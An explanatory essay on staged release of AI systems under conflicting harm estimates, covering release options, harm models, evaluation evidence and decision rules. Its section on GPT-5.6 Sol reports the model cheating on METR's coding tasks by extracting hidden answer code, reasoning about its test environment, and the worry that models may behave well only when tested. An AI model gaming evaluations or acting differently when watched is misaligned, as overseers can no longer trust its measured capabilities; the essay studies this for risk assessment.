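# Staged deployment of AI systems when harm estimates conflict

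## What is being decided, and the terms it needs

Staged deployment means giving people access to an AI system in steps, called stages. Each stage has its own users, capabilities, safeguards and length. When a stage ends, somebody has to widen access, leave it unchanged or withdraw it. A gate is the condition, written down beforehand, that determines which of these happens.

Choosing a first stage is fairly easy when everyone agrees on how much harm the system would do, but much harder when two competent teams produce estimates twenty times apart and the developer (the company that built the system) or a regulator has to act before anyone knows who was right. More testing may not help. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that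 it is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) pairs his remark with Anthropic's admission, made the same month, that after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

Waiting also means that people go without whatever good the system would have done. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act before the evidence is strong may produce useless rules, and those who wait may allow serious harm.

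*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines a deployment decision as settling whether, how and under what conditions a developer makes a system available. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) criticize the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for addressing "whether" but not "how". That is a little too strong, since some company policies respond to a crossed threshold by limiting a model to verified users. But such a rule still leaves open how many users to admit, which ones, and what would justify admitting more.

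### The options, and which of them a developer can undo

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

| Option | Who can use the system | What the developer can still do | Reversible? |
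|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Nobody | Everything | Yes |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Everything | Yes |
| Vetted partners | Selected organisations, under contract | Monitor and cut off partners who connect to its servers | Yes, unless partners hold a copy |
| Restricted features | A wider public, without certain capabilities | Monitor, and add or remove capabilities | Yes |
| General access by API | Anyone who opens an account | Monitor, limit the rate of use, update filters, close accounts | Yes |
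| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | Publish a new version and hope that users adopt it | No |

The last row, publishing the weights, differs most from the others. Internet platforms can take a published model down, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a motivated person can find a copy that somebody else stored or reposted. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse the release. They conclude that evaluations should trigger caution at lower levels of capability when a developer is considering publishing the weights. Decision theorists would say that the closed options have option value, which is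 the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

Publishing a model's weights can still be the right choice, because it lets outsiders audit the model, adapt it to neglected languages and run it where data may not leave the building. But if the developer has misjudged the harm, it cannot take the weights back.

Developers can restrict a system's features much more effectively by running it on a server than by publishing it with a part missing. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives an example of each approach. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate any text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it in full. Google's cloud service for image analysis recognises only the faces of a fixed set of celebrities,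 and Google limits which customers may use that feature.

"Reversible" in the table means that access can be withdrawn, not that consequences can be undone. Closing an account does nothing about malicious software that its owner has already written. The term also assumes that the weights do not leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) records that Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A contract may forbid partners who receive a copy of the weights to pass it on, but the developer has no reliable way to check whether they comply.

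The choice of option also does not determine how much use follows. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release (what is available, and to whom) from access, which also depends on whether people have the resources and skill to use what is available. The largest open-weight models need so much computing power that Tse and colleagues worry mainly about misuse by well-resourced actors.

### From GPT-2 to the restricted releases of 2026

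The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, which OpenAI released in stages over nine months in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the sequence. The smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (weights), came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and finally the full version with 1.5 billion. OpenAI feared the model would be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Between releases, its staff watched online forums with a history of disinformation, and four outside organisations studied the model under special agreements. They found some talk of misuse but almost no sign that anyone had carried it out, which helped persuade OpenAI to publish the largest version.

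Those nine months provided limited evidence, because the monitoring covered public forums, where Solaiman and colleagues concede that state-backed groups would have been hard to see. Each step also put weights on the internet, so OpenAI could not reverse a release once it was made. Meanwhile, students outside the company had replicated GPT-2, and one group published its version partly to show that it could be done, which weakened the case for continuing to withhold the model. The OpenAI team admitted that harms and benefits had been difficult to weigh before publication, and called for "principled decision-making frameworks".

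Later work supplied better options but no way to choose among them. Shevlane argued that the debate had focused on which information to share, and that it was more useful to ask how to structure access to a tool. His "structured access" combines controls on use (who may do what with the system) with controls that stop users from modifying or reproducing it to get around the first set. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API. Solaiman then arranged the options along a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Staging fits awkwardly in that list because it is a way of moving between levels rather than a level. The gradient does, however, separate the technical channel from whether access is gated or public, and a developer has to decide both. Restricted first releases returned in 2026, when, for example,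 Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public could use the model.

### Harm rates, and two kinds of not knowing

A harm rate is the expected harm per unit of use or time, for a stated kind of harm and stated safeguards, such as "three break-ins to hospital networks per quarter, with the cyber filters on." A description like "dangerous at hacking" is too vague to be a harm rate, because two people can agree on it while expecting very different amounts of damage.

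No laboratory test measures a harm rate directly. A test might show how often a model breaks into a simulated company network. To get from there to harm in the world, somebody has to assume how many people will try, how often they will succeed against real defences and what each success will cost. A set of such assumptions is a harm model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write one down for each route of attack:

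expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, then multiply by a factor for the form of release. The factor is 1 for public API access and less than 1 for gated access. It can exceed 1 for published weights because users can remove the safeguards. They acknowledge that the values they put in are their own guesses.

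A formula like this is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The UK's AI Security Institute first reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated intrusion in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later evaluation found 6 of 10. Using these success rates as P would double the expected harm. They should not be used that way, because a simulated network is only a proxy for a defended one.

The model set contains every harm model that the evidence has not ruled out. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, treats the equivalent list as the basic expression of a decision-maker's uncertainty. He warns that such a list includes only possibilities that somebody has thought of, which is also true of the model set.

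Decision theorists use "risk" in a narrow sense, for situations where the decision-maker knows how probable each harm model is or everyone concerned agrees on the probabilities. If the probabilities are unknown, the situation is one of ambiguity. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921 between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. Climate scientists use "deep uncertainty" to mean much the same as ambiguity.

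The standard illustration of the distinction comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when a red ball wins the prize, and most of them still prefer it when a black ball wins. No single belief about the second urn is consistent with both preferences, because one implies that fewer than half its balls are red and the other that fewer than half are black. This pattern is called ambiguity aversion, a preference for options with known probabilities over otherwise similar options whose probabilities are unknown.

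Whether a developer or regulator should share that preference is a separate question from whether people have it. Bayesians hold that a decision-maker should assign probabilities to the harm models, by judgement if necessary, and pick the option with the best expected outcome. Others, including Manski, want rules for people who find no such assignment credible.

Some of those rules rely on regret, which here is a quantity and not a feeling. The regret of an option under a given harm model is how far it falls short of the best option under that same model. Writing V(a, m) for the net result of option a if harm model m is true:

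regret(a, m) = [largest V(b, m) over all options b] − V(a, m)

Regret makes the cost of excessive caution visible. Withholding a harmless and useful system has a large regret even though nothing bad happens.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has finished a system. Releasing it in full would bring 10 units of benefit a quarter, and each incident would do 1 unit of harm. Testing so far has not ruled out either of two harm models. Under full release, model L predicts 2 incidents a quarter and model H predicts 40. The net benefit of full release is therefore +8 units a quarter if L is true and −30 if H is true, while the net benefit of withholding the system is 0 either way. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning and don't describe a real system.

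The two models could use the same test results and the same estimate of 400 misuse attempts a quarter, and differ only in the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. If that share is 0.5% in L and 10% in H, L predicts 2 incidents a quarter and H predicts 40.

The developer can also grant a share z of full access, from 0 to 1. Benefit and harm scale in proportion to z, so the net result is 8z under L and −30z under H.

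| Option | Net result if L is true | Net result if H is true | Regret if L is true | Regret if H is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold (z = 0) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Release a tenth (z = 0.1) | +0.8 | −3 | 7.2 | 3 |
| Release in full (z = 1) | +8 | −30 | 0 | 30 |

A tenth is never the best row in this table. The developer should release everything if L is true and nothing if H is true. Averaging the two models with fixed probabilities does not change this, because the average also rises or falls in a straight line with z, so the best choice is still to release everything or nothing, unless every z does equally well. A partial release therefore needs a further justification, either that the developer will learn from the first stage which model is true, or that it has good reason to hedge between models whose probabilities nobody knows.

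Unlike in the example, harm in real cases rarely scales in proportion to the number of users, because a developer can pick early users who are unlikely to do damage. z is therefore better understood as a share of exposure than as a head count. Anterola and colleagues calculate that keeping the added cyber harm from a highly capable model below $1 billion a year would mean cutting effective exposure to about 1.5% of what a public API allows. That figure rests on their unverified inputs, but a developer with good screening might meet such a target while serving far more than 1.5% of potential customers.

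The other simplification is counting zero incidents if the system is withheld, which assumes that nobody else is about to release something similar. If somebody is, some of the 40 incidents will happen anyway, and only the remainder, which specialists call marginal risk, should count against release. Marginal risk is a sensible quantity to ask for, although a series of releases that each add little risk can together add a lot.

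### The questions, in order

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) sets out a useful minimum for a release memorandum. The writer should name the period the decision covers, list the kinds of actor it affects, estimate each one's access with and without the release, give the evidence, and define what would reopen the decision. Writing the memorandum requires answering six questions, which come in this order because an early answer can make later ones unnecessary. For example, if another week of testing rules out model H, nobody needs a rule for choosing between L and H.

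1. Why do the harm estimates disagree, and could affordable evidence settle the matter before release?
2. If several harm models remain, which decision rule should choose among the options?
3. How much extra caution does ambiguity justify in its own right, over and above the harm that the decision-maker expects?
4. How large should the first stage be, and who should be in it?
5. Which observations will widen, hold or withdraw access, and will the developer still be able to withdraw it by then?
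6. Which of these decisions belong to the developer and which to a regulator? GPT-2's stages were OpenAI's own choice, whereas *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would put regulators in charge of the tiers of access.

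## Finding out why harm estimates disagree

Two teams may disagree about harm because they ran too few tests, in which case more testing will bring their estimates closer together. They may instead disagree because they made different assumptions about something neither team measured, and then another year of the same tests would not help. The developer needs to know which is the cause before it spends money on evidence.

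### Sampling error and identification problems

Sampling error is the part of a result that comes from chance, because the testers saw only some of the possible runs. It could explain why the AI Security Institute recorded 3 successes in 10 attempts for Claude Mythos Preview and later 6 in 10. If the model's true success rate had been 45% both times, two batches of ten would still differ by three or more successes about one time in four. A few hundred attempts would show whether the success rate had changed.

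An identification problem is one that would remain even if the testers could make infinitely many observations of the same kind. The economist Tjalling Koopmans formalised the distinction between these problems and those caused by having too few observations in 1949. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, explains that only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can help with an identification problem.

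Missing data is the simplest case. Suppose a developer audits 10,000 randomly chosen conversations but cannot read 200 of them because some customers' contracts forbid keeping records. Reviewers find 10 harmful conversations among the rest. If none of the unreadable conversations was harmful, the rate is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. If all of them were, it is 210 in 10,000, or 2.1%. Auditing a million conversations would not narrow this range, since about 2% would still be unreadable.

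Econometricians call this partial identification. The data and the assumptions narrow the range of possible answers, but not to a single number. The analyst can get a single number, 0.102%, by assuming that the unreadable conversations resemble the readable ones. That assumption is hard to defend here, because people who plan to do harm have a reason to seek out a contract without records. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility."

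When analysts ignore the trade-off, they produce what Manski calls "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. One team announces 0.1% and the other 2.1%, and outsiders conclude that someone has the facts wrong, although both teams have the same facts. He blames incentives, since scientists win recognition for strong findings and the public prefers simple answers. A developer with a product to sell has a further reason to prefer the low figure.

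The same is true of the running example, where models L and H differ only in the share of misuse attempts that get past the safeguards (0.5% or 10%). If a gap that large came only from sampling error, more testing would soon resolve it. If the testers made 100 attempts and chose H when four or more got through, and L otherwise, they would choose wrongly less than 1% of the time, whichever model was correct.

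So the disagreement must come from somewhere else. Say that ordinary testers got through in 0.5% of their attempts and a specialist team in 10%, and that both figures are solid. L then assumes that real attackers resemble the ordinary testers, and H that they resemble the specialists. If s is the share of the 400 quarterly attempts that come from people as good as the specialists, the expected number of incidents a quarter is

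400 × [0.005 × (1 − s) + 0.10 × s] = 2 + 38s

With no assumption about s, the answer could be anywhere from 2 to 40. If the developer assumes that at most 30% of attempts are skilled, the range shrinks to between 2 and 13.4. Assuming that none are skilled gives the most precise answer, exactly 2, but also the least believable one. Full release brings 10 units of benefit, so it breaks even at 10 incidents, when s is about 21%. The developer therefore only needs evidence on whether skilled people make more or less than about a fifth of the attempts, and rerunning the old tests will not provide any.

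### What a clean test record can show

Sometimes a system passes every run of a test, and it is tempting to treat its failure rate as zero. If p is the true probability of failure in each run, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 1 failure in 1,000. For a service with 100 million uses a day, that still allows 100,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300 million clean runs.

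This arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent and that the test prompts resemble what people will send. Thirty prompts, each reworded a hundred ways, provide much less information than 3,000 unrelated prompts. Additional clean runs reduce sampling error, but the bound still does not cover attack methods missing from the test, so the identification problem remains.

### Tracing the gap to an assumption

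The quickest way to find out why two harm estimates conflict is to have both teams write out their harm models in the same form. The number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success are usually enough, as long as both teams cover the same kind of harm, safeguards and period. The developer can then replace one team's inputs with the other's, one at a time, and see which replacement changes the estimate most.

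Differences in safeguards between tests are worth checking first because they are common and easy to fix. A test with the filters off measures what the model can do, so it overstates the harm from a filtered service. A test with the filters on also measures how well the filters hold, so it understates the harm from published weights.

Elicitation, the work testers do to draw out a model's abilities, is harder to compare. It includes writing better prompts, supplying tools and letting the model retry. Testers who put little effort into elicitation may conclude that a model cannot do something a determined user would get it to do within a week.

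Differences between simulated and live tests can turn out to be differences in elicitation. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers had a language model write programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. One might expect a simulation to flatter the model, but it did better with the real robot, where all three experiments produced the right DNA. The researchers suspect that in the simulation the model did not always check its own work. In the laboratory they kept running its programs and showing it the error messages until the programs compiled. Their result is a useful warning that simulations can err in either direction. It is not much more than that, since three successes out of three are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. (For so few runs one has to solve the equation exactly, because the 3/n shortcut fails.)

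### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Different scoring rules can produce different estimates from the same runs. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard software suite. The suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to the news site Transformer's article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time.

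METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
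|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

More runs would not close the gap between 11.3 hours and 270 hours, because the two figures come from different definitions of success. Sampling error is also large. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

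The better definition of success depends on which harm is being estimated. Someone who worries that Sol could automate AI research should count cheating as failure, because stealing an answer key is not doing research. For break-ins to computer systems, the dangerous skill is finding and exploiting hidden flaws, which METR normally counts as failure. Even so, the 270-hour estimate does not measure hacking ability, because it lies well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and the task lengths describe how long the honest solution takes a person.

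METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. Turning to a different kind of evidence was the right response to an identification problem, although some of that evidence came from the developer. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.)

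Two harm models remain plausible after this episode. In one, Sol is an ordinary leading model for its time that tends to cheat on tasks. In the other, it is considerably better at exploiting software flaws than its official score indicates. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions affect how often models cheat, so a sensible next step would be to fix the bugs, explicitly forbid the known tricks and rerun the affected tasks.

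METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A good test result could then come from either a well-behaved model or a deceptive one, and METR thinks telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

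### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology has the best evidence so far on what happens when real people use the models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to measure "uplift", or how much better people do with AI than without it. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Nobody taught the participants any techniques. The trial's main measure was how many participants completed three tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling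 DNA and producing a virus commonly used in laboratories.

Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) finished, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better at some tasks, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran a post-hoc analysis (one they had not planned in advance) that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

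Part of the remaining uncertainty is sampling error. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore consistent with harm models in which mid-2025 AI gave novices no help, slight help or moderate help in the laboratory, but it is strong evidence against a fivefold effect.

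A computer-based study of similar people found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This interval starts almost exactly where the laboratory trial's ends, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Both results can be true, because this study measured how well people answered questions about biology, while the laboratory trial measured how well they did the physical work.

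Their combined implications are less clear. One interpretation is that AI helps with the thinking, but the manual work stays difficult because it takes "tacit knowledge", which people acquire only through practice. If so, better AI would add little danger from novices. The competing interpretation is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice, in which case the danger grows as the advice improves.

A later reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, at least partly supports the second reading. It used the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had picked the right materials for assembling DNA and that only 12 of them had managed the assembly. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan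 that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29). But those 29 may have been the more able participants, and the others might have failed even with a workable plan. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. Their colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

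No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so this disagreement is unresolved. It also concerns only novices. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), points out that the trial directly addressed only one threat, and that it would be much harder to study whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons.

Even for novices, nobody knows whether the trial overstates or understates the real effect. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could practise each step separately, which made the work easier than it would be for someone working alone. But they may have used the models badly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, and in the computer study the models often did better on their own than the novices using them did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

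A developer can rarely wait for this kind of evidence. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Companies usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and planning its release. The METR essay proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. It adds that this works only if a developer can still tighten its safeguards after release, so it would not work for models with published weights.

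### From capability to damage

Even a perfect trial would measure what people can do, and a harm rate also depends on how many of them would do it and what would follow. For that step there is often nothing better than expert elicitation, which means asking knowledgeable people for numerical estimates in a structured way. (This is a separate use of the word from eliciting a model's abilities.)

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 forecasters before the laboratory trial's results were known. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it, both much too high. Virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, and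 superforecasters did best, with 8% and 16%. The groups were small, but the ranking is a reason to ask about a forecaster's track record as well as their field.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause a catastrophic disease outbreak in 2028, defined as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the middle half ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. So people who understood the laboratory question well could disagree about the probability of an outbreak almost as much as everyone else.

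When the forecasters learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell only to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved noticeably closer together, though this may be partly because they had seen one another's forecasts and followed the group.

Parry and colleagues then asked what it would mean if a future trial found a fivefold effect, with 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without it. The median outbreak estimate roughly doubled, to 0.7%. A harm model that multiplies attempts by success rate would have multiplied the harm from novices by five. One possible reason for the gap is that the question covered every outbreak caused by people, including laboratory accidents, and novices with AI account for only some of these. Harm models should therefore apply uplift figures only to the actors the study covered.

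### Why averaging hides the conflict

When two teams' estimates still disagree, averaging them can produce a figure that neither team believes, and that figure depends heavily on the type of average. Suppose one team expects a failure in 1 of every 1,000 uses and another expects 1 in 1,000,000. The arithmetic mean (half the sum) is about 1 in 2,000, while the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is about 1 in 32,000, about 16 times lower. At 100 million uses a day, the teams predict 100,000 and 100 daily failures, and the two averages give about 50,000 and 3,200.

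The arithmetic mean gives the expected failure rate for someone who thinks the two teams are equally likely to be right, and the higher estimate almost entirely determines it. The geometric mean is useful when being ten times too high is as bad as being ten times too low, but weighing those errors equally makes it very sensitive to tiny estimates. If the optimistic team changed its figure from one in a million to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would barely move, but the geometric mean would fall to one in a million.

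In the running example, whether full release looks worthwhile depends on which average is used. The arithmetic mean of 2 and 40 incidents is 21, so full release would lose 11 units a quarter. The geometric mean is about 8.9, so full release would gain about 1.1. A manager who saw only one of these results would not know that the other average reverses it, or that the teams disagree about how skilled the attackers are, which the developer could investigate.

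Pooling makes sense when harm estimates differ only because of sampling error, as when two batches of runs come from the same test on the same model under the same conditions. The developer should pool the individual runs rather than average the two reported rates, because averaging gives a batch of ten runs as much weight as a batch of a thousand.

### Writing down the model set

Once the developer knows which assumptions make the estimates differ, it can write down the model set, with one entry for each harm model. Each entry should give the kind of harm, the safeguards and the period, so that the entries can be compared. It should also give the assumption that sets the model apart, the evidence for that assumption, and an observation that would count against it. The model set for the running example might look like this.

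| | Model L | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing assumption | Attackers are about as skilled as ordinary testers | Attackers are about as skilled as the specialist team |
| Misuse attempts a quarter | 400 | 400 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 0.5% | 10% |
| Incidents a quarter | 2 | 40 |
| Evidence | Ordinary testers' results | Specialists' results |
| What would count against it | Real users trying the specialists' methods | Real attempts that are nearly all crude |

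Neither observation in the last row is available before release, which is one reason to consider a small first stage. Strictly speaking, the set also includes all the mixtures between L and H. Listing only L and H is enough here because the net result changes linearly with the number of incidents, so an option's worst result and its largest regret always occur at one of those two ends.

Manski points out that sample data ordinarily don't rule out any model, because almost any result is possible under almost any model. A developer therefore has to adopt a convention, such as dropping a model if the observed data would have had less than a 1% chance of occurring under it. Under that convention, three or fewer successes in 100 representative attempts would eliminate H. The convention would sometimes eliminate a true model, so the developer should choose the cut-off before seeing the data and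 consider the consequences of a mistake.

A set can be too narrow because it varies only the inputs the teams disagreed about. L and H both assume 400 attempts a quarter. If the real number is 4,000, L predicts 20 incidents and H predicts 400, and full release does more harm than good even under the optimistic model. Comparing the two estimates would not reveal this. The developer should therefore check where each agreed input came from and assign a range to any that rests on a guess.

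A set of models can also be too wide. If it includes every catastrophe that nobody can disprove, every system has the same terrible worst case, and a rule based on worst cases would lead developers to withhold even harmless systems, such as a spelling checker. Requiring a mechanism for each model, with some evidence for it, removes most of these catastrophes. But developers should not remove a model just because the available tests cannot refute it. For example, the possibility that a system behaves well only when it recognises a test has a clear mechanism, and METR has seen at least the beginnings of it in Sol, so a developer that cannot test this properly has to leave it in the set.

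## What each decision rule recommends

The developer in the running example has written down its model set, which still includes both L and H. It must choose a share z of full access for the next quarter. Full release gains 8 units if L is true and loses 30 if H is true, and withholding the system yields 0 either way. We assume for now that gains and losses are proportional to z and that the developer learns nothing during the quarter that it could use later.

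Decision theorists agree on one principle: never choose an option if another does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. They call the worse option dominated. For example, if a free filter stops some attacks and never hinders anyone, releasing the system without it is dominated. But the principle doesn't help the developer choose z, because a larger share always does better under L and a smaller share always does better under H. Manski points out that someone choosing among undominated options can call the choice reasonable but not optimal. There are therefore several competing rules, which give different answers in this example.

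### Expected utility

The oldest rule is to give each harm model a probability, or weight, and pick the option with the best average result. The Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens proposed this for games of chance in 1657. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices obey certain consistency principles acts as if they were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Utility measures how good a result is, here the net benefit in units.

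If w is the weight on H, then

expected result = z × [8(1 − w) − 30w] = z × (8 − 38w)

The value of full release is positive when w, the weight on H, is below 8/38, or about 21%. At a weight of 10%, full release is worth +4.2 units, and at 30% it is worth −3.4. The developer should therefore release everything if w is below this break-even weight and nothing if w is above it.

This 21% matches the break-even share of skilled attackers given earlier because a weight of w on H implies 2 + 38w expected incidents, and full release is worthwhile only if that number is below 10. The earlier figure is a fraction of attempts, whereas this one is a degree of belief in H.

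The break-even weight has a general form:

break-even weight = gain under L / (gain under L + loss under H)

Both the gain and the loss depend on the system's estimated benefit, which teams arguing about harm may not have examined. If the benefit were 15 units a quarter instead of 10, the break-even weight would be 13/38, or 34%. If it were 5 units, the break-even weight would be 8%.

The usual objection to expected utility is that the weights may be arbitrary. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, observe that people may be persuaded by Savage's principles that they ought to have probabilities and still not know which ones to use. In their example, five online calculators used the same medical details to estimate a 70-year-old woman's chance of developing heart disease within ten years, and their answers ranged from 11% to 27%. If a developer's advisers disagreed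 that much about the weight on H, the expected value of full release would range from +3.8 to −2.3 units. The advisers would also have less evidence than the calculators, which could draw on the records of many patients, because nobody has a record of many earlier releases of the same AI system.

A Bayesian can reply that the developer only needs to know whether the weight is above or below 21%, so a disagreement between advisers who say 5% and 15% doesn't affect the decision. A developer that must either release in full or withhold also acts as if the weight is on one side of 21%, even if it never states a number. This is a good reply when the plausible weights all lie on one side of the threshold, but it doesn't help when they lie on both.

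People who want to avoid weights sometimes pick the best-supported model and act as if it were true, which is worse. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls the general practice "as-if optimization" and argues that it needs testing against every possibility the decision-maker considers feasible. In the running example, a developer that thought L more likely would release in full even with a weight of 40% on H, at an expected loss of 7.2 units. The practice goes wrong because it leaves out how much greater the loss from a mistake is under H than under L.

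### Maxmin and Hurwicz's rule

Maxmin avoids weights altogether. The decision-maker finds the worst expected result of each option across the model set and picks the option whose worst result is best. The statistician Abraham Wald made it part of his theory of statistical decisions, which he set out in full in 1950. In the running example:

choose z to maximise the smaller of 8z and −30z

The smaller number is −30z for every positive share, so the developer does best by setting z to 0 and withholding the system.

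Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a more flexible version in 1989, for a decision-maker who can give a range of weights but not an exact one. The decision-maker evaluates each option at the least favourable weight in the range. If the developer puts the weight on H between 5% and 15%, full release is worth at least 8 − 38 × 0.15 = +2.3 units, so the developer should release. If the range is 5% to 30%, the worst value is −3.4, so the developer should withhold. Wald's version corresponds to a range of 0% to 100%.

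Neither version leads to a partial release here, because H is the worst case for every positive share, and under H less exposure is always better. Mixing two options helps under maxmin only when they do badly under different models. In Manski's example, the first option yields 1 unit in one state of the world and 0 in the other, and the second option does the reverse, so applying each to half the population guarantees half a unit. In the running example, mixing release with withholding doesn't help because withholding never does badly.

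The main fault of maxmin is that a single extreme model can determine the choice. If H predicted 11 incidents instead of 40, so that full release would lose only 1 unit under H, the developer would still withhold the system even if the gain under L were 8,000 units. Evidence against H also makes no difference until it is strong enough to remove H from the set. Under the convention of dropping a model that gave the observed data less than a 1% chance, the developer would withhold the system if H gave the data a 1.1% chance and release it in full if H gave the data a 0.9% chance.

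The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. The decision-maker averages each option's worst and best results, using a fixed degree of pessimism α between 0 and 1:

α × (−30z) + (1 − α) × 8z = z × (8 − 38α)

The developer should release in full if α is below 21% and withhold if it is above. The formula is the same as for expected utility, with α in place of w, but α describes how pessimistic the decision-maker is, and evidence does not change it.

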